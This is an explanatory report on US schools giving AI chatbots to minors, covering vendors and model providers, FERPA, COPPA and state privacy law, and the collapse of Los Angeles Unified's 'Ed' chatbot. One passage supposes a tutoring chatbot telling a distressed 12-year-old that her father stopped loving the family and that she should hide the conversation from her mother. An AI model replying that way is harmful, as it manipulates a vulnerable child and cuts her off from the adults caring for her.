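# Safety obligations when schools give AI assistants to students under 18

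## How a chatbot reaches students through school, and who answers for it

When a school gives a student under 18 an AI chatbot, the school and the companies behind the product must protect what the student types, take reasonable care that the tool does no harm, and arrange the purchase so that somebody can check both. A large school district may make this decision for several hundred thousand children, and most of those children and their parents will have had no part in it.

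A chatbot replies to typed or spoken messages using a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to produce more text. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot are designed for any user and any subject. With a teacher-configured chatbot, a teacher sets the task and the instructions and can usually read the conversations. Either kind is school-provided if students reach it through an account, licence or assignment from their school. A student's personal ChatGPT account is not school-provided, even if the student opens it on a school laptop.

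In Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a US survey from February and March 2026, 28% of school students said that their school gives them AI tools for schoolwork. 49% could open AI tools on a school computer, up from 36% a year earlier, so many students can reach chatbots on school computers even though their school hasn't supplied one. The sample was small (656 students, with a margin of error of 5.4 points) and included nobody younger than 14. Students from lower-income households were more likely than others to say that their school provides AI tools, and least likely to say that it has rules about AI.

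*AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026) found a similar picture among 1,254 principals surveyed between December 2025 and February 2026. About 24% had a licence or contract for an AI tutoring platform, and 58% had no written policy on generative AI. The question about tutoring platforms would probably miss a general chatbot bundled with the school's email. The paper weighted the answers to match schools nationally, but the exact percentages still deserve some caution because fewer than 2% of the invited principals took part.

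### Routes of supply

Schools can give students a chatbot most quickly through an education licence for a general-purpose product. Districts, the local public bodies that run most American schools, commonly rent email and document software from Google or Microsoft, and the same company can add a chatbot to those services. In August 2026 Google made Gemini available to school students of all ages. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) describes schools still deciding whether to allow it. At Plymouth High School in Ohio, students in a social studies class used Gemini for the first time on 28 August, while their teacher showed them how to word a prompt.

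Most students also have a device on which they can use a chatbot. In CoSN's survey of district technology leaders, *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), 90% of districts had a device for every middle school student and 78% had one for every student in the youngest classes, counting districts that let children bring their own (K-12 Dive, 2026). If a district doesn't want generative AI, turning it off across the whole district is very difficult and may be impossible, according to Klein's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026).

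Other schools buy a classroom product that one company has built on another company's model, such as MagicSchool or Khanmigo, which is made by the American non-profit Khan Academy. The company that sells the product is the vendor, and the company that runs the language model is the model provider. One product may have several providers. Khan Academy lists thirteen outside companies that regularly process its users' personal data, five of them for AI features: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models from many developers. A school that signs with Khan Academy has no contract of its own with most of these firms, and perhaps with none.

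A district or government can also commission a system to its own specification. Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest American district, did so with a chatbot called Ed. The buyer then has more say over the design and more responsibility for it, and depends on the contractor staying in business.

Sometimes the school buys nothing. A teacher asks the class to use ChatGPT to answer a homework question, and the students use whatever free account they have. In Campos and Singleton's survey, about 90% of principals who named a service reported that their teachers use ChatGPT, while MagicSchool and similar classroom products stayed in single digits. In *Are Chatbots Safe for Kids?* (Prothero, 2025), Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, says that federal student privacy law applies whenever students have to use a consumer chatbot for school, or feel that they have to,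 even at home. On that view, an assignment alone makes the school responsible, even though it has no contract with the company and no control over the data.

### One message, from the screen to the model and back

Suppose a twelve-year-old working on an essay in MagicSchool types, "I can't finish this, I haven't slept since my dad left." The company already knows who is writing. According to MagicSchool's *Notice of Magic School’s Practices Relating to Children’s Online Privacy*, a student can either enter a room code from the teacher and give a first and last name, or sign in through the school's own login system, which passes on the student's name, email address, grade and school identifier. The company may also collect the device's IP address and the time of the visit.

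The student's message goes first to the vendor's servers. MagicSchool explains that it checks messages there for anything concerning, using several classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "possible self-harm"), a search for particular words and phrases, and a further AI analysis. The vendor also "frames" the message by adding instructions that the student does not see. These give the purpose of the exercise, the age of the class, and subjects to avoid. The vendor then sends the instructions and the message to the model provider, and the model responds to them as a single text.

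The provider may be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another company, because MagicSchool uses the model it thinks performs best for each tool. The provider's model has its own safeguards, which shape or block the reply. The reply then goes back to the vendor, whose software checks it for safety and accuracy before it appears on the student's screen. All this takes seconds. If a filter has detected the remark about the father, the teacher and administrators get a notification in the product and an email.

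The exchange leaves a transcript of what the student typed and what the chatbot answered. The vendor keeps the main copy in data centres in the United States. Authorised teachers and administrators can read it, and a notice on the student's screen reads "Your teacher can see your activity in MagicSchool." Khan Academy also tells children that adults can see their chats. Its alert emails include details of the exchange, so a flagged message may also leave a record in someone's inbox. Khan Academy does not store the images that students upload, but when its system flags one, it sends the adult a detailed written description, which can remain after the image is gone.

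The model provider should keep no copy of a student's messages. MagicSchool has agreed "zero data retention" with its AI suppliers, under which they process a message only long enough to answer it and may not train on it. The school has to take this largely on trust, because it cannot inspect the provider's servers and is not a party to the contract between MagicSchool and the provider. The school can read transcripts, and when its own contract ends it can have student data deleted or returned within 60 days and ask for a written certificate of deletion. MagicSchool may still keep data once it has removed whatever identifies the student.

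When a school uses a general-purpose chatbot under an education licence, fewer firms handle a student's message because the vendor is also the model provider. No separate classroom vendor adds filters or a teacher's instructions, so the chatbot has these only if the licence includes them.

### Who controls what

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| School board | Policy, budget, and approval of major contracts |
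| Administrator | Accounts, which features are on, moderation settings, requests to delete data |
| Teacher | The task, the instructions where the product allows them, day-to-day reading of chats |
| Vendor | The hidden instructions, the filters, storage, the choice of model provider |
| Model provider | The model's behaviour and built-in safeguards |
| Parent | Nearly everything with a family account; with a school account, mainly requests to the school |
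| Regulator | Rules, guidance, investigations and penalties |

Privacy lawyers divide some of these roles between a controller, which decides why and how an organisation uses personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. MagicSchool's notice makes the school the controller and the company the processor. But in practice the processor has designed the product, written the filters and picked the model, and few schools have staff who could challenge those choices. A district can still stop using a product. Merod (2026) reported in *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* that Los Angeles has restricted AI tools for all its students for the 2026–27 school year while it reviews its policies.

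Parents lose the most control when the school, rather than the family, supplies the chatbot. Under MagicSchool's terms, the school can consent on a parent's behalf. A parent who wants to see or delete a child's data, or stop further collection, must go to the school, because the company will not act without the school's authority. MagicSchool also offers parents no way to monitor a child's use. Khan Academy lets a parent with a linked account read the child's Khanmigo chat history, but which adult is alerted to a problem and expected to act still depends on who supplied the chatbot. According to Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?*, the alert goes to the parent if the family supplied Khanmigo. If the district supplied it, the alert goes to a teacher, and in some cases to an administrator, even where a parent has a linked account.

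Regulators are mostly less directly involved. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can question companies directly. In September 2025 it ordered the owners of ChatGPT, Gemini, Character.AI and other services to explain how they protect children, Prothero reported. State education departments may do no more than advise. The Illinois State Board of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2026), which state law required the board to produce, leaves decisions about the purpose and use of AI to be made locally. It also warns educators that students may treat AI as a personal counsellor. Two Khan Academy executives sat on the expert panel that helped develop the guidance. They know how schools use these products, but their role also let a vendor help shape the advice its customers receive.

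### What changes when the school supplies the tool

A student who dislikes an app at home can delete it, but school attendance is compulsory and the teacher gives the marks. A student who refuses to use the class chatbot may lose credit for the work unless the teacher offers another way to do it. That weakens any argument that the student accepted the risks by logging in.

The school may also give students access to a chatbot they would not otherwise have. Khan Academy does not let anyone under 18 use Khanmigo unless a district or parent has given them access or a teacher has set a particular kind of essay assignment. A school may therefore agree to Khanmigo for a child whose parent never agreed to it at home, and the parent may not find out. *Schools Are Banning AI. Students Are Using It Anyway*, by psychoftech, describes a November 2025 University of Southern California survey which found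 that parents underestimate their teenagers' use of AI for schoolwork. The survey covered AI in general, but a tool inside a school account is, if anything, harder for a parent to notice than an app on a phone.

When a school approves a chatbot and gives it to students, families will reasonably assume that somebody has tested it. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* describes schools buying AI tools quickly, often with little independent evidence of their long-term effect on learning and with almost no means of evaluating them. The paper is about learning rather than safety, but a district that cannot tell whether a chatbot helps students learn has probably not tested how it responds to a child in distress.

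### Required, encouraged or merely permitted

How much a school owes its students depends partly on whether it requires, encourages or permits them to use a chatbot. It requires one when students cannot complete the work without it. It encourages use when it hands out accounts and recommends them but lets students decline without penalty. It permits use when it leaves a tool available or does not punish students who find their own. The adults who made the decision bear more of the responsibility when students have less choice.

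Surveys blur these distinctions. Campos and Singleton found that 48% of principals say their school actively encourages students to use AI, with clear rules, and that 46% discourage it without a ban. The only other option was a ban, so the survey cannot show how many students have to use a chatbot. Students also describe school rules differently from principals. According to K-12 Dive, the research organisation RAND found that only 9% of middle schoolers and 7% of high schoolers said their school permits AI for homework, and about one in three reported any schoolwide rule on the subject. Gallup asked about schoolwork more broadly and found that 74% of students knew of AI rules at their school, and that 65% of those students said they could use AI. Gallup counted "it depends on the assignment or teacher" as a yes, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

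The decision to require a chatbot often falls to a teacher. A school board may vote only to permit one, but a teacher may then set homework that depends on it, which makes it compulsory for the whole class. Education Week (2026) notes that many districts have no policy on which types of AI technology students and teachers can use, so the teacher may have no guidance on whether the assignment is allowed.

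### Privacy, care and purchasing

Three kinds of obligation follow. Privacy duties limit what the school and its suppliers may collect, share and keep. In the United States, these duties come mainly from FERPA, the federal law on student records, and COPPA, which covers online services that collect data from children under 13. The duty of care requires a school to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and a family may sue for negligence if the school does not. Purchasing duties cover the choice of product and the contract, including which suppliers the district vets, what terms it gets in writing, and whether anyone checks afterwards.

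*Safety Review of AI Tools in Education* (2026) is a one-sheet checklist from Fagen Friedman & Fulfrost, a law firm that advises school districts. The firm tells districts to vet both new AI tools and existing software that gains AI features, and to ask vendors for notice when their terms change, because an added AI feature may go beyond what the district originally agreed to. It also tells districts to work out whether they need parents' consent, and to find out whether the software monitors and responds when a student types a threat to themselves or others. In the same item, the firm suggests a limit on the district's own liability. It lists a liability waiver among the key components of a parental consent form, and a parent who signed one would give up claims against the district that chose the tool.

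## Student privacy law applied to one chat transcript

Suppose a 12-year-old is using her school's tutoring chatbot, which a vendor built on another company's model. Halfway through a set of fractions problems, she types that her parents are getting divorced, that her father moved out on Sunday, and that she can hear her mother crying at night. The chatbot answers, she writes more, and the vendor stores the exchange under her name.

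Most of the law on who may read, keep or pass on that transcript is older than the chatbot. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) dates from 1974, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) from 1998. COPPA protects only children under 13, so it covers this girl only until her next birthday. Many states have added student privacy laws that bind vendors directly.

### Is the transcript an education record?

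FERPA gives parents a right to see their child's education records. It also generally stops a school that receives federal education money from releasing those records without a parent's written consent. Both protections apply to a chat transcript only if it is an "education record". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026), material qualifies if it contains information directly related to a student and the school or a person acting for the school maintains it.

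The transcript is plainly about the girl, but it is harder to say whether anyone "maintains" it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Owasso Independent School Dist. No. I-011 v. Falvo* (2002). Kristja Falvo, a parent in Owasso, Oklahoma, objected to teachers having students score each other's papers and sometimes call out the results. She argued that this released education records without consent. The justices disagreed. They reasoned that to maintain a record is to keep or preserve it, as a school does in a filing cabinet or on "a permanent secure database", whereas a classmate holds the paper for a few moments. They also doubted that Congress meant parents to have a formal hearing over the grade on every spelling test, which would follow from Falvo's reading because FERPA lets parents contest the accuracy of education records.

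A stored chat fits much of that description. The vendor keeps it in a database, staff can open it weeks later, and the vendor, unlike a classmate grading a paper, acts for the school under a contract. But the Court pictured records kept by one central custodian, such as a registrar, and a set of fractions problems resembles homework. The Court expressly left open whether FERPA protects individual assignments after students hand them in. Justice Scalia agreed with the result but thought the central-custodian idea was wrong, because Congress had specifically exempted notes that a teacher keeps privately, and that exemption would be unnecessary if only the registrar's files counted.

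The Department of Education now reads the definition of an education record broadly. In March 2025 it told schools that, apart from statutory exceptions, the term covers all information a school maintains that relates to a student, whether or not the school treats it as part of the official file. In January 2026 it found California's education department in breach of FERPA over student plans kept in separate filing systems. Both actions concerned students' gender identity, a subject the administration had its own reasons to pursue, but the same reasoning applies to chat logs. Courts seldom interpret FERPA, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so a district could wait a long time for a ruling on chatbots.

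A school would be wise to treat the transcript as an education record. There is little doubt that it is one once an adult copies it into a counsellor's file, because even the Owasso district accepted that counselling records are education records. The girl's parents can then ask to read what she wrote, and the school must let them within 45 days. FERPA's regulations give this right to both parents unless a court order or similar document removes it, so the father who moved out on Sunday can ask to read his daughter's account of his leaving.

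### The school official exception and the two companies

Few schools get signed consent from every parent before a vendor stores student data. They usually rely on the school official exception, which allows a school to share records without parental consent with officials who have a legitimate educational interest in them. These officials include teachers, counsellors and clerical staff, and the Department added contractors to the regulation in 2008. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* defends the arrangement as ordinary agency, in which a vendor is in practice the school, just as the firm that runs a bank's website is in practice the customer's banker.

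One condition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) is that an outside party must perform a service for which the school would otherwise use employees. The tutoring vendor clearly meets this condition because schools employ tutors and teaching assistants. The model provider fits less naturally because no school would hire staff to run a language model, although it is fair to say that the provider supplies part of the tutoring.

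The school must also have direct control over how the outside party uses and maintains the records. In practice, it exercises this control through a contract that limits what the vendor may do with the data and lets the school order deletion. This control is largely nominal, but most schools use the exception this way. The school often has no contract with the model provider. It can instruct the vendor, which can then instruct the provider, but that is hard to call direct control.

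Zero data retention helps here because a provider that holds the girl's message only long enough to answer it is in much the same position as the children in Owasso who held each other's papers. The District Filing's *Tool Spotlight* (2026), from a small newsletter on school AI, reports that MagicSchool holds signed attestations of zero retention from OpenAI and Anthropic. A district can at least keep an attestation on file, but the newsletter still advises districts to sign a data privacy agreement before any student uses the product.

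The vendor may also use the transcript only for the purpose for which the school shared it, and may not pass it on without a parent's consent unless it does so on the school's behalf and the disclosure fits one of FERPA's exceptions. So the vendor can send the message to the model for a reply if its agreement with the school provides for that, but it could not let the model's provider keep the message to improve its next model. Fagen Friedman & Fulfrost gives districts similar advice about "open AI tools", by which it seems to mean tools that add students' words to a store of knowledge used beyond the school. The firm thinks this probably goes beyond a legitimate educational interest, so the school may need parents' consent.

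The exception also requires the school to use "reasonable methods" to limit each official to the records that he or she has a legitimate reason to see, which ought to mean that a login alone does not let an administrator read about the divorce. The school must also tell parents every year whom it counts as a school official. The U.S. Department of Education said in 2025 that many state and local agencies did not appear to be notifying parents properly of their FERPA rights. Even with a good vendor, a district that has never told parents that contractors can be school officials has a weak claim to the exception.

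On balance, a vendor with a careful contract meets the conditions. The model provider meets them only if it acts as the vendor's subcontractor and does not keep or reuse any of the transcript.

### A teacher pastes the chat into Claude

The next morning, the girl's teacher reads the exchange and copies it into Claude for Teachers to get help writing to the girl's mother. Anthropic launched this version of its chatbot in July 2026 for educators only. The student's account of her parents' divorce is now stored in a second product, one she has never used.

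*Anthropic Launches Claude for Teachers. Why Some Critics Are Concerned* (Langreo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's press release suggested teachers could analyse class data by uploading rosters, diagnostic results and attendance. The company said that it protected student information in compliance with FERPA. Mark Racine, who used to lead technology for the Boston schools, objected that Anthropic had skipped the district leaders who vet such tools. Amelia Vance of the Public Interest Privacy Center said that a company can't declare itself FERPA-compliant, because FERPA governs school districts. She said the district has to tell the company which exception it is relying on, or whether it needs parental consent, and a teacher can very rarely give consent in the district's place.

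Anthropic then revised its position twice. On 21 July it added a note that district and state policies determine whether and how teachers may use educational data in the product. On 28 August it updated its announcement, *Claude for Teachers*, to state that using identifiable student information "requires authorization from the school or district", and rewrote its examples so that teachers upload de-identified work. The same day it launched a free version for whole districts, in which an administrator accepts the terms once for everybody. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, described the change less firmly than Anthropic did, as a clarification that teachers who upload student work might breach FERPA without district approval.

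On a help page, Anthropic tells an individual teacher that she is the "Controller" of the data she submits, a role from European data protection law that MagicSchool gives to the school. Further down, it tells her not to include identifiable student information unless her school or district has authorised her to make that decision. The second statement is right about FERPA, but a teacher who reads only the first could easily believe that she can decide for herself whether to share student information.

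FERPA allows a school to disclose de-identified records without consent, but the school must remove everything that identifies the student and reasonably conclude that nobody could work out who the student is from the other information available, including earlier releases. Deleting only the girl's name would not meet this standard, because many of the staff could still identify her from the detail that her father moved out on Sunday. Sparks describes how software could make such a match too. In its example, one upload contains a student's essay about a family fight on holiday in Maine, and another contains a teacher's request for a supportive letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce straight after a trip to Maine. Sparks notes that nobody has yet studied this with student data, but research on other anonymised data shows that current models can often re-identify people from background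 facts and writing style.

### Why the family cannot sue under FERPA

If the school mishandles the transcript, a parent can complain to the Department of Education's Student Privacy Policy Office. The office can investigate, send the school its findings and set out what the school must do to comply. A school that still refuses risks losing federal money, and the Justice Department can take it to court. But the Department of Education may end funding only if the school is failing to comply substantially and will not correct this voluntarily. FERPA's only real sanction against companies is to bar a school from giving records to an offending company for at least five years.

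The girl's parents have no claim for damages under FERPA. An undergraduate at Gonzaga University, whom the courts called John Doe, wanted to become a teacher. A university employee overheard one student tell another that Doe had committed sexual misconduct, and reported the allegation, with Doe's name, to the state agency that certified teachers. Doe found out months later, when the university refused him the character affidavit he needed. A jury awarded him $1,155,000, including $450,000 for the university's violation of FERPA.

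In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Doe's FERPA claim. Doe had brought it under section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue over violations of their federal rights, but the majority held that FERPA's privacy provisions create no such rights. The provisions direct the Secretary of Education not to fund institutions with a "policy or practice" of releasing records. They concern an institution's general conduct rather than what happened to one student, and Congress had set up a separate complaints process for violations. Justice Breyer, who agreed with the result, added that the definition of an education record is so broad that schools can't always tell what they may reveal, which would make private suits for damages unpredictable.

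This leaves the girl poorly protected if an employee forwards her chat to a friend. One leak may not amount to a policy or practice. Her family would have to rely on state law, as Doe also did with tort and contract claims.

The rules may change. Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026) lists FERPA revisions that the Department planned to begin in September 2026, covering the definition of education records, disclosure to vendors, complaints and enforcement. The firm thought the proposal might include a right for parents to sue. A regulation probably could not create that right alone, because the Court in *Gonzaga* required Congress to create such rights in clear terms. Tech Policy Press' *The case for making edtech companies liable under FERPA* asks Congress to make vendors directly responsible for their own compliance. The *LIFE with AI Act*, a Senate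 bill, would widen the definition of education records and let parents see parts of a vendor's contract before the school signs it, according to the Senate HELP Committee's summary.

### COPPA and the school's consent

COPPA puts its duties on the company. If the company's service is aimed at children under 13, or the company knows it is collecting their personal information, it must tell parents what it collects and get "verifiable parental consent" before collecting it. The company must take reasonable steps to make sure the person consenting is a parent, such as by requiring a signed form, a card payment or a video call. A tick-box is not enough, because the child could tick it.

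Parents can also review what the company has collected, have it deleted and refuse further collection. The company may not require a child to give more information than the activity reasonably needs. This last rule works well for a registration form with too many questions, but it does less for the girl, because an open text box collects whatever a child types and nobody asked her about the divorce.

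The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, accepts that a school can consent on parents' behalf. The vendor must first tell the school what it collects and how it uses and discloses the information, and the school can agree only to an educational purpose. The school could therefore let the vendor store the exchange for her teacher to read. The vendor would need consent from her mother or father, rather than the school, to use her remarks about her parents' divorce to show her advertisements or build a commercial profile of her.

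In 2023 the FTC applied these limits to Edmodo, a platform on which teachers ran virtual classrooms. Edmodo collected students' names, email addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and device identifiers, and used some of this data to show advertising on its free service. It estimated that about 600,000 children under 13 used the platform in 2020. Its terms made schools and teachers "solely responsible" for complying with COPPA and for getting advance written consent from every parent. This clause was at the bottom of the second page of the terms, which users did not have to open before signing up. The terms mentioned a sample permission slip but, according to the complaint, did not link to one.

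The FTC alleged that Edmodo had broken the COPPA rule and had engaged in an unfair practice by shifting its duties to schools. The agency had never before made an unfairness charge over a company's dealings with schools. It told the industry that companies remain responsible for complying with COPPA. The proposed order banned Edmodo from using children's information for non-educational purposes and required it to delete any models or algorithms developed from data collected without proper consent. The deletion requirement matters more now than it did in 2023 because AI vendors have obvious uses for children's conversations. The $6 million penalty was mostly symbolic, since the order suspended it because Edmodo could not pay, and the company had already closed its American service.

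In April 2025 the FTC published its first major revision of the COPPA rule since 2013, and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Finalizes COPPA Rule* highlights a requirement for separate parental consent before a company discloses children's data to third parties. The rule exempts disclosures that are integral to the service, which should cover sending the girl's message to the model for an answer. When it adopted the rule, the Commission treated disclosure for training AI as not integral.

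The revision did not change the position of schools. In January 2024, the FTC had proposed writing schools' power to consent into the rule. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the proposal would also have required contracts that divided responsibilities between schools and vendors and gave schools control over the personal data. The final text, the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), omits these provisions. The Commission explained that the Department of Education intended to amend the FERPA regulations and that it did not want the two sets of rules to conflict. For now, a school's authority to consent on behalf of the girl's parents still rests on FTC guidance.

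The agency can also act when a company breaks a promise to protect student data. Its 2026 order against Illuminate Education followed a breach that exposed the data of 10.1 million students, including health-related information. The FTC alleged that a contractor had warned Illuminate of security weaknesses almost two years before the breach, and that the company told schools about it late. Illuminate must now delete personal information that it does not reasonably need. This may be the most useful duty for the girl, because hackers cannot steal a transcript that the vendor has deleted.

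### California, New York and Illinois

State laws fill some of the gaps. California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA), in force since 2016, covers material that a student creates or provides while using a school service, so it can be applied to the chat without first settling whether the transcript is "maintained". New York's Education Law 2-d dates from 2014, and Illinois strengthened its Student Online Personal Protection Act (SOPPA) in 2021.

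| | California (SOPIPA) | New York (Education Law 2-d) | Illinois (SOPPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Duties bind the vendor with or without a contract; a separate state law sets contract terms | Written contract with a data security and privacy plan and a parents' bill of rights | Written agreement, which the school must post online |
| Advertising | No targeted advertising or sale of student data | No sale, and no marketing or commercial use | No targeted advertising, sale or rental |
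| Breach notice | None in SOPIPA; the state's general breach law applies | Vendor tells the school within 7 days; school tells families within 60 | Vendor tells the school within 30 days; school tells families within another 30 |
| Penalties | None in SOPIPA; up to $2,500 per violation under the unfair competition law | Up to $1,000, rising to $10,000 for repeat violations; more for hiding a breach; loss of access to student data for up to five years | Attorney general can seek up to $50,000 under the consumer fraud law |

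New York has the most demanding contract requirements, and its regulations count a click-through agreement as a contract, so a teacher who accepts a vendor's terms online may create obligations that the district has never considered. Illinois gives parents the most access to information, including the agreement itself, which they can read on the school's website. In California, the vendor's duties apply even if the contract is weak. But California's SOPIPA and Illinois's SOPPA both exempt general-audience services. They would cover the girl's tutoring product, but probably not a consumer chatbot account that she used because a teacher told the class to.

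None of the three gives parents an express right to damages, so enforcement depends largely on how willing state officials are to act. In the Illuminate case, the attorneys general of California, Connecticut and New York settled with the company for $5.1 million in November 2025, while the FTC's order carried no fine. Marashlian, in *FTC's Proposed Consent Order with Illuminate Education*, calls this a striking divergence in regulatory appetite. A district that relies on a vendor's assurances about FERPA can overlook state law. Shipman & Goodwin's *Anthropic launches free Claude for Teachers AI tool* warned schools of this risk in Connecticut, where the state's student data law also applies to what teachers put into Claude.

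### What the chatbot tells her

These laws govern how the transcript is handled as data and have very little to do with the quality of the reply. Suppose the chatbot told the girl that divorce is hard, that it was not her fault and that the school counsellor would be a good person to see. Or suppose it told her that her father had probably stopped loving the family and that she should keep the conversation secret from her mother. The vendor would have complied equally well in either case if it stored the transcript securely, showed no advertisements and deleted the transcript on time.

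One federal law, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment, restricts certain surveys of students without parental consent, including some about family relationships and mental health. Congress had questionnaires in mind, and applying the law to a chatbot that asks a child how she feels about her father leaving would require a broad reading. The FTC could act against a vendor that falsely advertised its product as safe for children, but only after the harm had occurred, and only if the vendor had made that claim.

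FERPA also does not require anyone to read the transcript. The girl's mother can request it if she knows it exists, but she may wait up to 45 days. COPPA and the three state laws do not require the vendor to notice that a child is unhappy or to test how its product replies to unhappy children. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) argues that states and the Department of Education could use their existing purchasing powers to address insufficiently tested tools. A contract can also go further than the law; the teachers' unions' agreement with Microsoft, for example, bans companion chatbots. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said she hopes to see such safeguards "embedded in law" (Modan, 2026, *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*).

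## The "Ed" chatbot in Los Angeles, a failed purchase

In March 2024 Los Angeles Unified launched Ed, a chatbot for students and parents that it had commissioned from AllHere, a small company in Boston. The district disconnected the chatbot about three months later, after AllHere ran short of money and put most of its staff on unpaid leave. By then the district had paid about $3 million. The contract contained some of the protections that lawyers recommend, including a limit on where AllHere could store student data, but there is little public evidence that anybody checked whether the company complied.

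### From the tender to the shutdown

Ed, which appeared on screen as an animated sun, was meant to answer families' questions about everything from bus schedules to upcoming tests. According to Education Week (2024), the Los Angeles school district also hoped it would raise academic skills, improve attendance and help children develop socially and emotionally. The district asked companies for proposals in February 2023. In June, The LA Local reports, it approved a five-year, $6.2 million contract with AllHere.

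Joanna Smith-Griffin, a former teacher, founded AllHere in 2016. Its main product texted families to reduce absences. It isn't publicly known why the district thought this company could build Ed. In September 2024, The 74, an education news site, asked the district for all the bids and its evaluation of AllHere. Seventeen months later, a paralegal in the district's legal office replied to ask whether the site still wanted them (Keierleber and Moore, 2026, *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal*).

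The same article describes a calendar invitation for an "AllHere Meeting" at district headquarters on 18 January 2023, before the tender came out. Debra Kerr, a consultant for AllHere and a longtime friend of the superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, had called the meeting and invited Smith-Griffin and several senior district staff. Nobody has confirmed that it took place. Carvalho has said that he had no role in choosing AllHere and that the company won the contract through the legally required bidding process. Kerr says AllHere owes her a $630,000 commission, about a tenth of the contract's full value, though that claim is in dispute.

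LAUSD's *Cone of Silence* rule now forbids vendors to contact officials about a contract from the time the tender is released until a winner is publicly recommended. Even if the rule applied in 2023, it would not have covered a meeting in January.

Carvalho presented Ed on 20 March 2024 at an event with the governor and the mayor. He said 55,000 students in 101 schools could use it immediately, with the rest of the district to follow by autumn. The district later described a much smaller trial, in which a few schools each tried Ed with a sample of students and parents. Reporters from the *Los Angeles Times* had trouble finding anyone who had used it. When The Markup (2024) asked how the chatbot had performed, a district spokesperson refused to answer.

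On 14 June AllHere announced on its website that it had furloughed most of its employees because of its financial position. Chapman (2024), in *Future of LAUSD's AI student chatbot in doubt 3 months after launch*, broke the news twelve days later. Smith-Griffin had left the company, and the district had removed the chatbot because AllHere no longer had staff to supervise it. AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September.

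### The whistleblower's account of student data

Chris Whiteley was AllHere's senior director of software engineering until the company laid him off in April 2024. Weeks before the collapse, he emailed warnings about Ed to district officials, the district's independent inspector general and the state education department. He told Keierleber (2024, *Whistleblower*) that none of them replied.

His complaint was about the prompt, the text the software sends to the language model. To tell a parent a child's maths grade, a chatbot like Ed has to look up the grade in the district's records and include it in the prompt. Whiteley alleged that Ed put students' personal information into every prompt, whether or not the question called for it. In Keierleber's account, a user who typed only "Hello" got back the student's grades, progress towards graduation and other personal details.

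Whiteley also alleged that seven out of eight requests went to servers abroad, including in Japan, Sweden and Canada, and that outside companies logged the data. He gave The 74 source code in which a Microsoft AI service processed prompts on foreign servers. The contract required Ed to discourage families from typing in confidential information. That would have given families little protection if the software was adding such information itself, where they could not see it.

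The district replied that it took the concerns seriously and pointed out that the contract barred AllHere from storing student data outside the United States without the district's written consent. In a statement quoted in EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024), it said it had "closely reviewed" Ed for compliance with privacy law and its own policies. According to LA School Report, Carvalho said that AllHere had denied the allegations.

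The district's reply does not fully answer the complaint. Whiteley said that foreign servers processed the data, but the clause the district cited restricts storage, so a server that processes a prompt without storing anything may not breach it. The alleged logging by outside companies is more serious because district policy barred contractors from disclosing student information to others without parental consent, and schools are expected under FERPA to keep direct control of their records.

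Whiteley's account carries some weight because he had worked on the system and could supply code, but the company had just laid him off as a manager, so he may also have held a grudge. No official body has published a view on his account. LA School Report found that the inspector general's investigators interviewed him on 2 July 2024, one day after The 74 published his story. The inspector general's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 do not mention AllHere. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Carvalho also promised a task force of outside experts, which he expected to need about three months. Keierleber and Moore could find no trace of its conclusions 19 months later.

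There is no evidence that hackers obtained student data through Ed. In June 2024, a criminal offered to sell Los Angeles student records stolen from the cloud company Snowflake, but the district said its investigation had found no connection with AllHere. The district also said that Ed had no direct link to its student database at Snowflake. The contract had called for Ed to "seamlessly integrate" with that database, so either AllHere built something different from what the contract described or the district's statement was wrong.

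### The criminal case and the superintendent's resignation

In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. The alleged victims are AllHere's investors, not the schools. According to *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), she told potential investors in 2021 that AllHere had earned about $3.7 million the year before, when it had earned about $11,000. She allegedly listed New York City's schools as a customer when they were not. Prosecutors say she obtained nearly $10 million, and later created a fake email account for the company's outside financial consultant and used it to send false financial information to her largest investor.

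These are accusations, and Smith-Griffin pleaded not guilty in December 2024. The court postponed three conferences in 2025 to give both sides time to discuss ending the case. As of March 2026, the court file showed no activity after the last postponement, in September 2025, and no trial or changed plea has been reported since.

The second investigation became public on 25 February 2026, when FBI agents searched Carvalho's home and office and Kerr's home in Florida. Unnamed sources cited in *LAUSD Superintendent Carvalho Breaks Silence on FBI Raid of His Home, Office* (Blume, Winton and Mejia, 2026) said the warrant concerned AllHere. The authorities have not publicly confirmed this or released the warrant or the affidavit behind it. Two days after the search, the school board voted 7–0 to put Carvalho on paid leave.

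He resigned on 21 June. The Associated Press's *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search* (2026) reported that authorities had not accused him of any crime. Prosecutors had still not charged him a month later, and no report of a charge has appeared since. They had not charged Kerr either when Blume and colleagues wrote in March.

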